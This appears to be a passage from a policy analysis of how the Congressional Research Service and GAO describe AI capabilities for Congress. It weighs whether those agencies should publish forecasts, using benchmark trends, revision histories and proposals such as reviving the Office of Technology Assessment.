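In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but for every job, they gave the same chance by 2116. Some AI company leaders, who have a financial interest, have suggested much earlier dates. AI has sometimes improved faster than forecasters expected.

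Committee staff would learn from those roughly 50 words that forecasts exist, that they conflict, and whose interests to consider when reading them, but the committee still wouldn't know when to act.

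## How well does this treatment of forecasts serve members of Congress?

CRS and GAO mostly describe AI at a single point in time, so a member needs to know how long those descriptions stay accurate. Four of their statements about capability are dated clearly enough to check. In each case, newer evidence was already public when the paper came out.

### Four statements and what happened next

On August 4, 2023, CRS told Congress that yearly gains on many benchmarks were "marginal," quoting an edition of the AI Index that mostly covered 2022. GPT-4 had been out for almost five months. Two years later, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described a "staggering performance improvement attained over the space of just one year." Google had a product to promote, but the AI Index was reporting large gains by then too. According to a summary of the 2026 edition on the website Claw Times, AI performance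 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

Google's report also suggests that progress will get harder to measure. Benchmarks tend to cost more and take longer to build as models improve, because fewer experts can write hard enough questions. A CRS analyst in 2028 may therefore have fewer good public numbers to cite than Harris had in 2023.

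GAO's table of 25 models, published on June 20, 2024, described the market as of April. OpenAI released GPT-4o between those dates, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same week as the report. GAO labeled the table with its date and could have done little more. That October, GAO wrote that companies release new models "multiple times per year," so any such list will be incomplete within months.

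The other two statements come from GAO's Spotlight on AI agents, published on September 10, 2025. One was that the best agent in a study could finish only about 30% of the tasks. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 33.14% on the same benchmark in June. That is 58 of the 175 tasks instead of 53, so GAO's number was slightly out of date but not misleading at the time.

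Programmers who adapted Xu and colleagues' benchmark found problems with many of the automatic graders they had copied so far. Some graders marked correct answers wrong because of minor formatting differences, so the agents may have been a little better than 30% suggests.

Academics also cite old scores. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, a research paper from December 2025, gave the benchmark's best result as 24%, which came from an earlier version of the benchmark study. GAO had used a newer figure three months before.

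Other tests show how much agents have improved since. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) returns to a test of workplace tasks, of which GPT-4 completed 43% in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% in June 2026. The share of tasks on which the best agent accidentally did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% to 2.5%. WorkBench is much easier than the benchmark GAO cited, on which GPT-4o completed only 8.6% of tasks, so the 89% doesn't show how well agents would now do on that benchmark.

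The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is harder and measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

GAO's fourth statement was that current agents "are limited to specific purposes." Soni and colleagues partly agreed, writing that developers had tuned most of the strongest agents for one kind of work. But they had also built a single agent, with a handful of general tools, that matched or beat specialized agents at repairing website code, answering research questions and doing office tasks.

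By January 2026, researchers were testing general agents on work that has little to do with programming. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of assignments from investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, the best of eight agents completed 24.0% of the tasks. Later that year, Claude Opus 5 reached 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Agents still failed more than half of these tasks, but "limited to specific purposes" no longer described them well.

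| Statement | Published | Age of the evidence | Already public by then | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gains "marginal" (CRS) | August 4, 2023 | Mostly from 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year, on a newer coding test |
| Table of 25 models (GAO) | June 20, 2024 | About two months | GPT-4o, May 2024 | New models several times a year |
| Best agent finishes about 30% of tasks (GAO) | September 10, 2025 | Up to six months | 33% on the same test, June 2025 | Remote Labor Index, a different test: 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
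| Agents "limited to specific purposes" (GAO) | September 10, 2025 | Not given | One agent for three kinds of work, June 2025 | 24.0% to 43.5% on banking, consulting and legal tasks during 2026 |

### Revisions and production times

CRS can correct an old statement by revising the product, but it does this unevenly. EveryCRSReport, a website that republishes CRS's work, lists only the original version of CRS's August 2023 overview. CRS still listed that overview in its February 2025 index of AI products (Congressional Research Service, 2025), when companies were already selling reasoning models. By November 2026 CRS had dropped it from the index, and none of the written products there is an obvious replacement.

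| CRS product | Versions |
|---|---|
| General overview of AI, R47644 | 1, from August 2023 |
| Generative AI overview, IF12426 | 5 by April 2025, 22 months after the first |
| Highlights of the 2023 executive order, R47843 | 8 by April 2024 |
| Data centers and energy, R48646 | 8 by May 2026 |
| AI agents and cyberattacks, IF13151 | Published in January 2026, updated in February and reportedly in July |
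| AI and biosecurity, IF13269 | Published in July 2026, updated in November |

The first and third rows differ sharply. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) reached version 8 about five months after President Biden signed the order. CRS seems to revise more readily when the law changes than when the models do. The February update to the agents paper, for example, was about a cybersecurity law that had lapsed. This makes sense because CRS has so many lawyers and policy analysts, and because a new statute is easier to notice than a gradual improvement in software.

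GAO publishes new products instead of revising old ones, and the large ones take a long time to produce. Its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects came out nearly two years after Senators Markey and Peters asked for it. If the same request led to GAO's two reports from 2024, which seems likely, those took roughly 12 and 16 months.

The WorkBench scores give a rough idea of how much AI can improve during such delays. The best agent failed 57% of the tasks in March 2024 and 11% in June 2026, so the failure rate halved about every 11 months on average. At that pace it would fall by almost two-thirds during a 17-month study, but by only a sixth during the three months GAO needs for a Spotlight. Progress isn't that smooth, and other tests would give different numbers, but a committee that wants to know what AI can do now should probably ask for a Spotlight.

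### The argument for leaving forecasts out

John Neumann, managing director of GAO's science team, and Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, describe their work as "objective, nonpartisan analysis," backed by the agency's standards for reliability. Those standards seem to be a good reason for caution about AI forecasts, though Neumann and Thomas weren't writing about such forecasts.

Readers can check a test result today, but they have to wait until 2030 to check a prediction about that year. Xu and colleagues blame the argument over AI and jobs partly on a lack of objective benchmarks. Some people say AI could automate most human labor within a couple of years, while others doubt that language models can reason at all. An agency helps both groups more by reporting careful tests and their limits than by predicting a date.

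Projections from trends in test scores can also be badly wrong. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reports a top score of 4.17% as of mid-2026, on what appears to be the Remote Labor Index. Someone who extended the trend from 2.5% would have predicted about 5% or 6% by November. The actual score was about seven times that. If GAO had published that projection, Congress would have had false confidence that agents were improving slowly.

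GAO's caution about agents also matched informed opinion at the time. *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune a month before the Spotlight, reported that researchers thought agents had "a long way to go." Because GAO has to satisfy outside reviewers, it would have had trouble publishing anything much bolder.

Second, a forecast can lose an agency political support. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, judged that the prospect of a near-perfect missile defense was too remote to guide national policy. Missile defense was one of President Reagan's favorite programs, and its supporters attacked this capability forecast. The forecast has held up well, but a Republican Congress closed OTA in 1995. Members mainly complained about cost and duplication, so Carter's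 paper was probably a small part of the reason at most. Still, a CRS director could reasonably conclude that accurate forecasts don't protect an agency.

Third, members get more than the published papers. GAO gave technical advice on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024, to dozens of committee and member staff. It answered one committee chair's request about a draft AI bill in less than 24 hours. By phone, an analyst can find out what a member is planning, give a rough guess about the next two years and explain why it might be wrong. If the same guess appeared in a public paper, a campaign could quote it in an advertisement without the explanation.

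### The argument against

Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy nonprofit, argued nearly the opposite at a House Science Committee hearing on April 8, 2025. Fist (2025) said that DeepSeek had "caught Washington off guard" although the company's research was public. As a result, officials at first had only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. He argued that to compete with China, the government "needs to look further into the future."

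Fist was criticizing the government in general, not CRS or GAO. But his complaint fits CRS's paper on DeepSeek, which came out almost three months after the hearing and still relied on the company's own unconfirmed figures.

Judging by Fist's own numbers, a forecast would have prepared Congress for a cheap Chinese rival to American models, but not for one quite as cheap as DeepSeek reported. He estimates that the cost of matching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek's V3 was about as good as an American model from eight months earlier. On that trend, V3 should have cost about 2.5 times less to train than the American model. By DeepSeek's reported figure, it cost closer to ten times less.

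Members who get no forecast have to make their own, and the easiest one is that next year will look like this year. Suppose a member read the Spotlight in September 2025 and began work on a retraining program for office workers. The bill takes a year to pass, the Labor Department takes another year to set up the program, and the first students finish in 2028. The member has planned the program around an agent that fails 70% of its tasks. GAO didn't predict that agents would stay that unreliable, but the 30% success rate it reported doesn't show how fast that rate was changing.

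Both agencies warn readers that AI is changing quickly, but a warning without a number or a direction is hard to use. A member can't tell from it whether to expect 35% or 90%, and a staff member who reads the same sentence in every paper will soon skip it.

The reply about confidential advice is better, and GAO offers briefings at the end of the Spotlight. But a briefing only helps an office that knows to ask for one. Reporters, state legislators and rival experts never hear the advice, so they can't point out mistakes in it. And if GAO's scientists give members rough forecasts in private, it's hard to see why GAO couldn't publish some of them with the same caveats.

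GAO could also have reduced the problem without forecasting, by printing the best score from the earlier version of the study, 24%, next to the 30%. That would have given readers a fact they could check and a reason to ask what came next.

### How members and committees have used the work

The known examples of congressional use mostly involve definitions and the wording of bills. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), a background paper for an October 2023 hearing on managing AI's risks, describes AI as a range of technologies and application areas "such as natural language processing, facial recognition, and robotics." The summary of the Congressional Research Service's overview, published about 11 weeks earlier, has the same list in the same order. Committee staff probably borrowed the sentence, though both texts could have come from an older source.

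The committee's paper then explains "narrow AI," a term from the passage that Harris left out of the new overview. So the staff apparently still wanted to distinguish today's AI from something more general, and had to get the wording from another source.

GAO says more about its influence on legislation. In 2023 and 2024 its experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and the staff of five members. They also advised one committee's staff, sometimes overnight, for six months before the committee voted on several important AI bills. GAO doesn't name the bills, but it mentions topics: how the government buys AI, training in quantum cybersecurity, and preparing for infectious disease. People drafting a bill on buying AI need some idea of what vendors will be selling in a few years, but GAO doesn't say whether its advice covered that.

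GAO's technology experts also testified at six hearings in those two years, on subjects including AI, and the agency helped committees prepare for hearings 15 times, in one case by drafting questions for witnesses. Drafting questions may be an underrated way to handle forecasts, because a member can ask a chief executive who is under oath what the company expects its models to do by 2028, and GAO doesn't have to endorse the answer.

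Individual senators have used GAO mainly to request studies. Peters and Markey requested the first report on generative AI, and GAO (2025) addressed its study of federal agencies to Peters, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee. The most ambitious legislation on future AI, which requires the Pentagon to study AGI, doesn't obviously draw on either agency's work. CRS described that requirement after Congress had passed it, and the bill's definition of AGI doesn't match any of CRS's.

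### Proposals for more capacity

The oldest proposal is to bring back OTA. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress would only need to fund it and appoint a board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left it out. The office apparently remained closed in late 2026. A new OTA could take on the long studies that CRS's format rules out, but the original OTA's studies often took a year or two, which is a serious weakness for a subject like AI.

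The National Academy of Public Administration considered a new agency in its 2019 review but instead recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and adding a small advisory office. GAO's science team has more than tripled in size since then, and in March 2025 GAO told Congress that it had "substantially closed" the gaps the academy had found. This self-assessment counts products and consultations but doesn't measure whether members understood the technology better.

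Further growth looks uncertain. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half, although Congress kept it about level for fiscal 2026. Even a much bigger team would need a reason to forecast. GAO could already devote a horizon report to the long-term future of AI, but it chose other subjects for 2026.

Fist's proposal goes furthest. He wants a dedicated federal team to predict what unreleased models will be able to do, using published research, code and other early signs, and forecast their effects on national security, especially in cyberattacks and biology. He suggests putting it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can hire flexibly and pay relatively well. He also thinks the team needs people who have worked on the largest models. Many of them are in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is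 over 45.

By late 2026 the government had parts of this. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published its own tests of DeepSeek's models that fall. Executive Order 14409 added classified tests of new models' cyber abilities a year later. Both sets of tests measure models that developers have already built, which is much easier than predicting what the next ones will be able to do. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must produce a forecast, but its subject is AGI and its main focus is defense.

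A forecasting team in the executive branch would also leave Congress dependent on an administration that may want to promote AI or regulate it. GAO could check the team's work, much as it audits other agencies, by comparing the team's past forecasts with what happened. GAO wouldn't have to make forecasts itself, and members would learn how much to trust the team's later ones.
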